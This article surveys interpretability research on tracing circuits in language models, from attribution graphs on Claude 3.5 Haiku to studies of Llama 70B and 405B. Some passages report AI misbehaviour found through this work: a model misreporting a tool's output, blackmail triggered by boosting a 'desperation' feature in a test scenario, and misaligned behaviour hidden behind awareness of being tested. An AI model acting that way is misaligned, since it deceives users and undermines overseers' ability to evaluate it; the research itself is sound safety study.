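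The next step is pruning. A feature can influence the output through a chain of other features, so the researchers need to count indirect routes as well as direct ones. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves only one edge in 500. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a looser one left 236 and captured more of the computation.

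Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand. In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one group.

The transcoder may reach the same outputs as the original model in a different way, so the researchers check the graph by changing groups of features in the original. They often have to push a group to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero has too little effect.

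These tests are less independent than they may seem because the attention patterns stay frozen, so a change to one feature is almost bound to have the predicted direct effect on the next. Checking whether the later effects in the chain also appear is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

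The graph contains both a two-step route and a direct one. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups then both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the answer. In the direct route, "Dallas" features connect to "Austin" features without going through "Texas".

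Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

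They then tried to change the intermediate step from Texas to California. To find the California features, they made a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

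The swap is the most convincing evidence. If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have made it answer with California's capital. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that link and how much from the step through Texas, and it covers only one sentence pattern.

Haiku also completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

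### A small model first

Anthropic had the weights of every Claude model and enough compute to train a 30-million-feature transcoder on Haiku. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues developed and evaluated much of the method on the 18-layer model, which had been pretrained on general text but not trained further.

The compute required is a likely reason. To justify the cross-layer design, the researchers had to compare transcoders of several sizes with ordinary neurons and with the simpler kind that has a separate transcoder for each layer, and each transcoder needed its own training run. In one comparison, the cross-layer version shortened the average path from prompt to answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Even on the small model, graphs took so much compute that the researchers evaluated them on only 260 prompts.

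A transcoder for a small model can still be very large. If the 18-layer model's residual stream were only as wide as GPT-2 small's, its largest transcoder would have about 77B parameters by the same calculation as before, more than Chinchilla. Anthropic has not published the width of either model or the number of layers in Haiku, so the true totals are unknown.

The two models gave similar results on at least one task, adding two-digit numbers. Both use parallel routes, one of which works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. For 36 + 59, the routes combine to give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The 18-layer model has the same families of features, but they are less precise. It got 98.6% of such sums right, compared with 100% for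 Haiku.

Results from the small model would have been less useful for understanding Haiku's other behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared between languages made up more of the computation in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. Haiku's features also often represented richer ideas than those of the 18-layer model. Similarly, simple tasks looked much the same across model sizes in Pythia, but some patterns changed.

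### The other three quarters

Lindsey and colleagues say that their success rate of about a quarter is hard to measure precisely, because it depends on what they found satisfying and which prompts they chose to try. The published examples are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

Many of the failures come from freezing attention. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already explained this kind of copying in much smaller models by studying attention heads, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

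Error terms caused other analyses to fail. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and random capitals, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. They also found that features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A bigger transcoder therefore captures more of the computation but leaves researchers with more features to group by hand.

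Broader checks gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, the influence a graph assigned to a pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. In the 18-layer model, one layer after a change, its effects were similar in the original model and its substitute, but the differences grew over the following layers. The graphs are thus more reliable for short chains than for long ones.

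Lindsey and colleagues conclude that tracing may reveal a hidden motive in some safety audits, but that finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, so anyone can inspect the features and question the researchers' labels. But the weights are closed, so nobody outside the company can suppress the Texas features and see what Haiku answers, trace a prompt that Anthropic didn't choose, or estimate the success rate on a random sample of prompts.

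Outsiders also cannot tell how large a model the method has worked on. Anthropic has not published a parameter count for Claude 3.5 Haiku or the 18-layer model, and the number of layers is a poor guide to size, as the Pythia models show.

Outsiders can look for the same mechanisms in open-weight models. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), for example, used open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to repeat part of a later Haiku study. But a result in Llama, matching or not, would not show whether Anthropic was right about Haiku.

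### Later circuits in Claude models

Anthropic has continued to trace circuits in models it sells. Its publications don't show how much similar work OpenAI and Google DeepMind do on their own products.

The July 2025 update, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), added attention to the graphs. An attention head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream. If that stream is a sum of features, the score for each query and key is a sum over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. Kamath and colleagues listed the pairs that contributed most and measured how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

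In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads attended to names, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching on the "name of aunt or uncle" features, Haiku no longer repeated "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many if the attention of the rest was frozen. The difference suggests that other heads were compensating, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

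Kamath and colleagues also studied multiple-choice questions, as the Chinchilla team had. When Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, its features for "correct answer" were active at the option 1945. Certain heads tended to attend to such features, more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one. The findings partly explain how heads recognise the right option, a question the Chinchilla team had left open, though they come from a different model.

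The new method uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear. An edge may therefore describe what happened on one prompt without holding for similar ones.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it is not given the width directly. An attribution graph linked features for the previous line's width and the current position to features for the remaining space, and linked those to the line break. Gurnee and colleagues then examined the geometry behind these features and found that Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Each feature covers one stretch of the curve, a simpler description that would not have been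 visible from a list of separate features.

A year after the Haiku papers, Anthropic was using graphs on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a case in which the model misreported the output of a software tool. The tool had returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer.

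The researchers suspected that the model meant to mislead the user, because features related to deception were active. But the graph indicated that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, a route from that earlier result competed with a route from the tool's output, and the model wrote the earlier result, 491. The deception features became active after that, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had then detected the mismatch.

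This circuit-tracing result comes from a frontier model in commercial use and answered a practical question. However, it covers a single episode, which Anthropic presents as a simplified diagram. The supporting evidence comes from other ways of reading the model's activations, and the account includes no test in which researchers blocked one of the two routes.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used connections between transcoder features, without tracing a full circuit, to predict which of several similar features would change a model's answer. For example, two features responded to "green", but only one changed the answer to a question about the colour of grass when suppressed. The other mainly fed features for the numerical colour codes used in programming.

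To rank a feature's connections, the researchers scaled each one by how often the two features are active together, because features that are never active together can have strong connections that do nothing. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to find the one that mattered in each. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, its score improved from 0.446 to 0.355 when it also saw the connections. The method also picked out a "desperation" feature in Claude Haiku 4.5. Boosting that feature made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario.

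### Reading and steering without a circuit

Much of Anthropic's other work on production models reads internal activations or changes them (steering) without tracing how the model computed them. These methods show that a concept is present or that changing it affects the output, but they don't identify the circuit, the chain of components in between.

The system card for Opus 4.6 reports that early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In five such conversations, Anthropic used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, and found that Opus 4.6 had represented the user's supposed native language long before it switched. Researchers also suppressed a direction associated with being tested, which moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. These findings help in judging the model's safety, but they don't show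 how it inferred the language or recognised the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, has a long section on the model's internals. Its headings include automated monitoring of activations and steering against the model's awareness of being graded, but none mentions attribution graphs. Anthropic concluded from this work that the model represents some reckless actions as transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic had also monitored activations on a large scale while training an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

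Monitoring suits this purpose because it can cover many conversations. While training Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic found that one class of features that represent being tested was active for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 transcripts. An attribution graph explains only one output on one prompt, and someone then has to interpret it. Developers can therefore use monitoring to find the rare cases worth tracing.

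Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces another way to read activations and applies it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same position and later ones, then averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts. The resulting matrix turns any activation at that layer into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, at that position or later. While Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

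The researchers could also alter these representations. When they removed the ones related to being in a test, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that were otherwise hidden. The averaging makes the method easy to apply to any prompt, but it discards the details of how the model used a concept on that occasion, which a circuit is meant to explain.

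## Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B: sizes set by released tools and benchmarks

Gemma 2 2B is convenient for attribution graphs because it has ready-made transcoders. Llama 3.1 8B has none in the main open library, so its popularity is probably due more to benchmarks and to methods that work without transcoders.

### Models with ready-made transcoders

Early transcoders were for small models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) trained them for models with 120M, 410M and 1.4B parameters, and used them to study the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small.

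In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, its free library for making attribution graphs, with examples from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues took one set of transcoders from Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind release, and trained most of the others themselves (*circuit-tracer*, 2025). The last two rows of the table come from PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a later offshoot of the library as of May 2026.

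| Model | Listed by | Transcoder type | Trained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | May 2025 | Per-layer | Google DeepMind |
| Llama 3.2 1B | May 2025 | Per-layer | The library's authors |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | August 2025 | Cross-layer | The library's authors |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | November 2025 | Per-layer | The library's authors |
| GPT-OSS 20B | May 2026 | Cross-layer | Probably the library's authors |
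| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | May 2026 | Per-layer | Google DeepMind |

A per-layer transcoder writes only to the layer it reads from. Cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs but are harder to train. Google DeepMind and a team working with Anthropic trained nearly everything in the table, so two companies have largely determined which models outsiders can trace this way.

The smallest models are also the easiest to use. In November 2025, a researcher could make graphs of Gemma 2 2B or Qwen3 4B on Neuronpedia without writing code, but Google's free Colab notebooks had enough memory only for Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB of GPU memory for larger models. Another tracing tool on Neuronpedia offers Qwen3 1.7B and also helps explain why attention features attend where they do.

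The library was also designed to run the whole model on one GPU, so a 70B model would be too big for an 80 GB GPU. Gemma 3 models need the library's second way of running models, which is still experimental, slower, and less memory-efficient.

Outsiders can run tests on a supported model that they can't run on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which at first gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They then set the Texas features to −4 times their original activation and the California features to 10 times theirs. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%.

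Ready-made transcoders only partly explain why so many of the models studied are between 1B and 10B. Four of the 19 papers in the hand count make attribution graphs, and only *CodeCircuit* does so on a model that the library included at launch. The other three trained their own transcoders or used neurons instead.

### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computation needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two open models, assuming an H100 GPU runs at half its peak speed. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures. The parameter counts use the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, and the costs assume a round price of $3 per H100-hour.

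| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2M | 5M |
| Training tokens | 1B | 3B |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours | 210 | 3,844 |
| Implied transcoder parameters | 63B | 383B |
| Cost at $3 per hour | $630 | $11,500 |

The 9B model is roughly four times the size of the 2B one, but its transcoder takes 18 times as much computation. A factor of 7.5 comes from using more features and more training tokens. The remaining factor of 2.4 arises because the larger model has a wider residual stream and more layers for each feature to write to.

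These costs are low enough for many research groups, but they cover only one training run, and finding good settings usually takes several. Memory is another obstacle. At 16 bits, the weights of a 383B-parameter transcoder would fill ten 80 GB GPUs, and training needs more memory than that.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers, or about a million in total. They report that training on 300M tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 GPU-hours, or about $410 at the same price.

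By the rule of thumb above, a transcoder with about 20B parameters should have taken only about 20 GPU-hours at half of peak speed. The run may have taken longer because it went over its data more than once. If it didn't, half of peak speed looks optimistic for an academic group, and the 9B transcoder would cost around $77,000 at this run's efficiency.

Much of the difficulty is engineering. Training a cross-layer transcoder requires activations from every layer of the model, which for the Llama run would have needed about 20 TB of disk space. Draye and colleagues cut this to around 4 TB by storing the numbers at lower precision and compressing them, which introduced some error. They also had to divide the features among the GPUs, because a transcoder for a model much larger than GPT-2 soon becomes too large for a single GPU.

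Companies such as Anthropic have not released their code for training cross-layer transcoders, and Draye and colleagues believe that theirs is the first open implementation to train one for a 1B model. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* had announced trained transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B in August 2025. For several months, then, outsiders could easily study that model but had no comparable code for training transcoders on another.

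Groups can avoid most of this cost by using simpler units. Ameisen and colleagues expect per-layer transcoders, and even graphs of raw neurons, to yield interesting findings.

### The models in a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) also steers researchers towards the same models. It has public leaderboards for new methods, and its designers supplied the first results for four open models. They also trained a fifth model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that researchers can check the circuit a method finds against the correct one.

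The benchmark has four tasks. It includes IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits because researchers have studied them heavily. The designers added two less familiar tasks so that methods would not become too specialised. One is a set of multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, such as asking for the colour of a box after stating that it is brown. The other is ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part.

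The table gives each model's accuracy. Parentheses mark the pairs without results in the benchmark's main comparison of circuit methods.

| Model | IOI | Addition | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | (65%) | 100% | 79% | (59%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | (37%) | 100% | (73%) | (58%) |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | (0%) | (6%) | (3%) | (3%) |

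That leaves out nine of the 20 pairs. The designers skipped arithmetic for Gemma and Qwen because those models split numbers into digits, so a two-digit answer takes more than one token. As a general rule, they think a model should do a task well before anyone looks for its circuit, which excludes GPT-2 small from every task but IOI. Accuracy doesn't explain every gap, though, since Qwen is left out of the easy science questions with 73% accuracy while Llama is included on IOI with 71%.

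The accuracies help explain why researchers have moved to models larger than GPT-2 small. Studying science questions requires a more capable model, and 2B parameters are enough for the easy ones. Larger models have no such advantage on IOI, where the two smallest models are more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B.

*MIB* scores each method on circuits of many sizes to make the comparison fair. Its faithfulness measure works like the recovery score for a single patch. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than the model with every component replaced, and 1 means it matches the full model's logit difference. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. On this score, 0 is best, and randomly chosen edges get around 0.7.

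The benchmark has results for two methods only on models below 1B parameters. Patching every edge directly took too long on larger models, and learning which edges to keep needed too much memory. The benchmark's circuit scores for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B therefore all come from faster alternatives, mostly gradient estimates.

Direct patching wasn't always better, even where it was feasible. On IOI it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the best result for that model, but 0.49 in Qwen2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Direct patching was so slow that the designers ran it on few examples, and they suspect they used too few. It also tests edges one at a time, and those results may not predict the effect of removing many together.

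EAP-IG did best overall, but its circuits were less faithful on harder questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.01 on IOI and 0.22 on the difficult science questions (lower is more faithful). Results from simple tasks may therefore make circuit discovery in 8B models look more reliable than it is.

The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The designers used existing sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope and a similar release for Llama. The autoencoders' features worked no better than the individual numbers in the model's activations. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing a model just because someone has trained features for it, although the test did not cover transcoders.

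### A 2026 study of how models grade text

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) is not in the hand count, but it studied larger models than most papers that are. It used Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 3 12B and 27B. All five ran in TransformerLens, and the main method needed no transcoders, so the researchers could use models without them.

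The researchers wanted to explain why a model's judgment of a text depends on the answer format. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether the sentences were similar.

The study covered grammar, logical consistency, sentence similarity, helpfulness and the sentiment of reviews. For each task, the researchers paired prompts that had the same wording and number of tokens but deserved opposite ratings. They measured the output by the expected rating, the sum of each rating from 1 to 5 multiplied by its probability.

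They then scored each edge with a version of edge attribution patching that treats connections at different text positions as separate edges, which matters when a model has to compare two sentences. They set the sign of each score according to which prompt in the pair had the higher rating, so that opposite pairs didn't cancel out. Like other gradient estimates, the method stays practical for very large graphs, such as the one for Gemma 3 12B's grammar task, which has roughly 1.46 million candidate edges.

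Restoring 200 edges or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference in rating in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task. The researchers also traced circuits for yes/no or similar versions of the same questions. They called the part the circuits shared the "latent evaluator" and the rest of each circuit "task formatters". For grammar in Gemma 3 12B, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed were shared, nine were specific to ratings and five to yes/no answers.

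To test this division, Feldhus and colleagues copied the shared part's activations from a prompt that earned a high rating into a yes/no prompt that would normally get a negative answer. If the shared part carries the judgement, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5 7B, the answer became positive at least 99% of the time on similarity, logical consistency and helpfulness. They conclude that the model forms a stable judgement and that the inconsistency arises when it converts that judgement into an answer.

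The evidence is much less consistent in the other models. On sentence similarity, the same test changed 5% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 97% in Gemma 3 27B. On logical consistency, it changed less than 5% in every model except Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers attribute most failures to the formatters, which they think become more selective in larger models. They acknowledge that the shared part may itself depend on the format in some cases. If they had studied only Qwen2.5 7B, their explanation would have looked far more general than it is.

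The circuits were also less reproducible in the largest model. When the researchers traced the grammar circuit separately on two halves of the data, the top 100 edges overlapped by 76% in Qwen2.5 7B and 34% in Gemma 3 27B. They suspect the larger model has several equivalent routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that overlap fell similarly from the smallest to the largest Pythia model they studied.

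Compute limited how thoroughly the researchers could check the circuits. They capped each task at 100 to 500 pairs of prompts. They compared their method with the slower ACDC, but had enough compute for only ten pairs on two models. The two methods' edges overlapped by just 2% to 3%. This was above chance, and their results matched more closely on which components mattered, but so little overlap is weak support for any particular list of edges.

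### Released features above 10B

Tools for finding features in models above 10B are easier to get than tools for connecting those features into circuits. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Neuronpedia now lists sparse autoencoders for Olmo 3 32B and Goodfire's sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B. But sparse autoencoders can't replace transcoders in circuit-tracer's graphs, because they don't imitate an MLP's computation.

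Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's release for the Gemma 3 family, includes transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration uses the 27B model, the largest in that family. Researchers who rely on this release therefore can't study a model larger than 27B, however much compute they have.

Even below that limit, the largest transcoders can need too much memory. Feldhus and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 to study the MLPs in Gemma 3 12B, but they only had enough memory for the version with about 16,000 features per layer. A version with 262,000 would have shown finer distinctions. Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and a residual stream 3,840 numbers wide, so the larger set would have about 97B parameters, eight times as many as the model. The smaller set has about 6B.

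They looked at which of these transcoders' features were most active at the points their main method had identified, rather than making attribution graphs, which would have required much more GPU compute. Many features only indicated that the next token would be a number, while a few were more active for low ratings. The researchers had to interpret the features by hand because nobody had published descriptions of them for Gemma 3 12B.

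## Open models of 70 billion parameters and more, studied outside their developers

A few outside groups have studied models much larger than the largest in the hand count, which had 31B parameters. Two studies that first appeared in early 2025, just before the count begins, worked out how 70B Llama models do a task, and one repeated its main experiments on a 405B model. Two projects on the even larger DeepSeek-R1 found features or directions in its activations, but not circuits.

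### Learning a rule from examples

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied how models pick up an abstract rule from a few examples. Five of the six were at Princeton University and the sixth was at Microsoft Research. They tested 13 open-weight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 72B, and studied Llama 3.1 70B in the most detail.

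Each prompt contains two groups of three random tokens, then a third group with its last token missing. Under the rule ABA, the first and third tokens match, so the token after "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe" should be "ks". If the groups followed the rule ABB instead, the missing token would be "ixe". The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on which words usually occur together. Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of these prompts right.

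The researchers proposed that three kinds of attention heads do the task in order:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within a group and record each one's role (A or B) instead of the token itself.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the roles in the earlier groups to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished group and copy it to the output.

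To find the heads, the researchers used activation patching with two kinds of prompt pairs. In the first kind, one prompt follows the pattern ABA and the other follows ABB, but "ks" is the right answer to both. It plays role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. When a head's output is copied from the second prompt into the first, the answer should stay "ks" if the head carries the token and switch to "ixe" if it carries the role.

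The second kind of pair instead keeps the roles the same and changes the correct token. Both prompts follow ABA, but "ks" and "ixe" trade places in the last group. Only a head that carries the token should then affect the answer.

The researchers scored each patch by

s = [f\*(y\*) − f\*(y)] − [f(y\*) − f(y)]

where f gives the logits on the normal run and f\* gives them on the patched run. The original answer is y ("ks"), and y\* is the answer they expect if the patch works ("ixe"). This is the numerator of the recovery score in the TransformerLens tutorial, without the division.

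The university-led team looked for symbol abstraction heads by patching at the last token of each complete group, and for the other two kinds by patching at the end of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so patching every head once for each of 200 prompt pairs takes about a million runs. Chinchilla is the same size and has the same number of heads, but the team that studied it ran a narrower search, cutting the candidates to 45 components before patching.

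With so many heads, some would score well by chance. So the researchers randomly swapped patched and unpatched results 5,000 times and set a threshold that at least one head in the model would pass by chance less than 5% of the time. Fairly few heads passed, and their layers matched the proposed order.

Other tests supported this finding. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token of a group to the one it matched, and retrieval heads attended to the token the model was about to output. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. To do as much damage with random heads or low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's heads.

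The heads don't separate roles from tokens perfectly, since the outputs of the first two kinds still contain some information about the particular tokens. But a simple classifier trained on those outputs could tell ABA from ABB with more than 98% accuracy on tokens it had never seen, so the outputs also represent the rule in a way that doesn't depend on the tokens.

This is a circuit in the sense that its components account for a behaviour, but it is less complete than the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. It consists only of attention heads, and the evidence that one kind of head feeds the next comes mainly from the heads' layers, their attention patterns and what their queries and keys represent. Wang and colleagues had tested such links in the IOI circuit directly with path patching.

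### Was a 70B model necessary?

All nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families had the three kinds of heads and did the task almost perfectly when given ten examples. The smallest of these was Gemma 2 2B. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

A researcher who studied only GPT-2 small would therefore have missed this circuit, but could have found its main stages in Gemma 2 2B. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-2 XL, with 1.5B parameters, is not much smaller than Gemma 2 2B.

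A well-equipped university group could also run the 70B model. The researchers ran it in TransformerLens on two 80 GB H100s. Qwen2.5 72B also needed two, and each of the smaller models needed one.

The same three stages appeared in two other tasks, one with patterns of letters and one with pairs of synonyms or antonyms. The individual heads were less consistent across tasks. A head's scores on the letter patterns and the ABA task tended to agree, but correlations involving the word pairs were low or negative. The tasks share the order of the steps, much as the Pythia models did for IOI.

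*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel) followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The circuit was already working before the models were accurate. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none.

### Tracking beliefs in models from 14B to 405B

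*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder task, in which the model reads a story and has to say what a character believes a container holds. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, Bob knows what is in the bottle but not what is in the cup, so the right answer when asked what Bob believes the cup holds is "unknown". Some stories add a sentence saying that one character can observe the other.

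The researchers chose models by accuracy. The table shows some of the instruction-tuned models they tested.

| Model | Neither character sees the other | Story says who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 32B | 81% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88% | 97% |

Only Qwen2.5 14B and the two largest Llama models scored above 80% in both conditions, so the researchers studied those three. The task rules out most of the models that circuit papers usually study, but it doesn't require 70B parameters. Qwen2.5 14B did better than models twice its size.

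Most of the work was on Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. The researchers wrote down an algorithm that the model might use, then patched activations to see whether the model's answers changed as the algorithm predicted. They called the algorithm's basic step a lookback. In a lookback, the model stores a label next to a piece of information and puts a copy of the label at a later token. When the model has to use the information, attention heads match the two copies and fetch the information.

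In this task the labels record order, such as "first character" or "second drink". The patching results suggest four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model labels each character and container as first or second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, it stores those labels at the drink that belongs with them, along with the drink's own label.
3. At the end of the prompt, it matches the character and container in the question to the right drink's label, which it holds there from layer 34 to layer 52.
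4. In layers 52 to 56, it uses that label to fetch the drink itself.

The evidence for the last two steps is especially persuasive. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second, in Carla's cup, is coffee. In another, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers asked the model what was in Carla's cup in the coffee story, but copied in the residual stream at the last token from the tea story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the stream held the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the coffee story. The copied value evidently meant "first drink".

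The "correct letter" heads in Chinchilla also used a mixture of an option's position and its letter. The two studies used different tasks and models, but both found large models using a position in a list to retrieve an answer.

When a story says who can see whom, the model seems to use another lookback. The researchers copied activations from a story in which a character can see the other's actions into one in which the character can't. Copying only the activations for the sentence about visibility worked up to layer 23, and copying only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Copying both worked from layer 10 on. They concluded that between layers 23 and 31 the model connects the two parts of the text, but they couldn't determine exactly what information it retrieves.

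Prakash and colleagues ran the 70B model on two 80 GB A100s, which are older data-centre GPUs. They used the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to repeat the patching experiments from the main part of the paper on Llama 3.1 405B, again with 80 cases per experiment, and found the same mechanism. They also found it in Qwen2.5 14B.

On the 70B model, the team also searched for the directions in the residual stream that carry each label. They didn't repeat this on the 405B model because it would have taken too much compute. The 405B results show in which layers and at which tokens the model holds the information, but not how it separates one label from everything else there. The team also ran the 405B model at 8-bit precision, which changes it slightly.

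The study describes an algorithm and where its steps happen. It does not identify a circuit like the one for IOI, because the main experiments replaced the whole residual stream at a token instead of the output of one head or MLP. The researchers also looked for heads whose weights align with the directions they had found in the 70B model, but this is weaker evidence than patching those heads.

The stories are also very uniform. The researchers could repeat only some of the experiments on an existing set of more varied stories. The 70B model seemed to use the same steps on those stories, but it stored the labels along different directions. None of the three models reliably handled the stories that say who can see whom when there were three characters instead of two.

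### How the National Deep Inference Fabric works

Researchers write experiments for NDIF's shared models in ordinary Python, using the NNsight library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, for example, changed three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with only three lines of code. The change made the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

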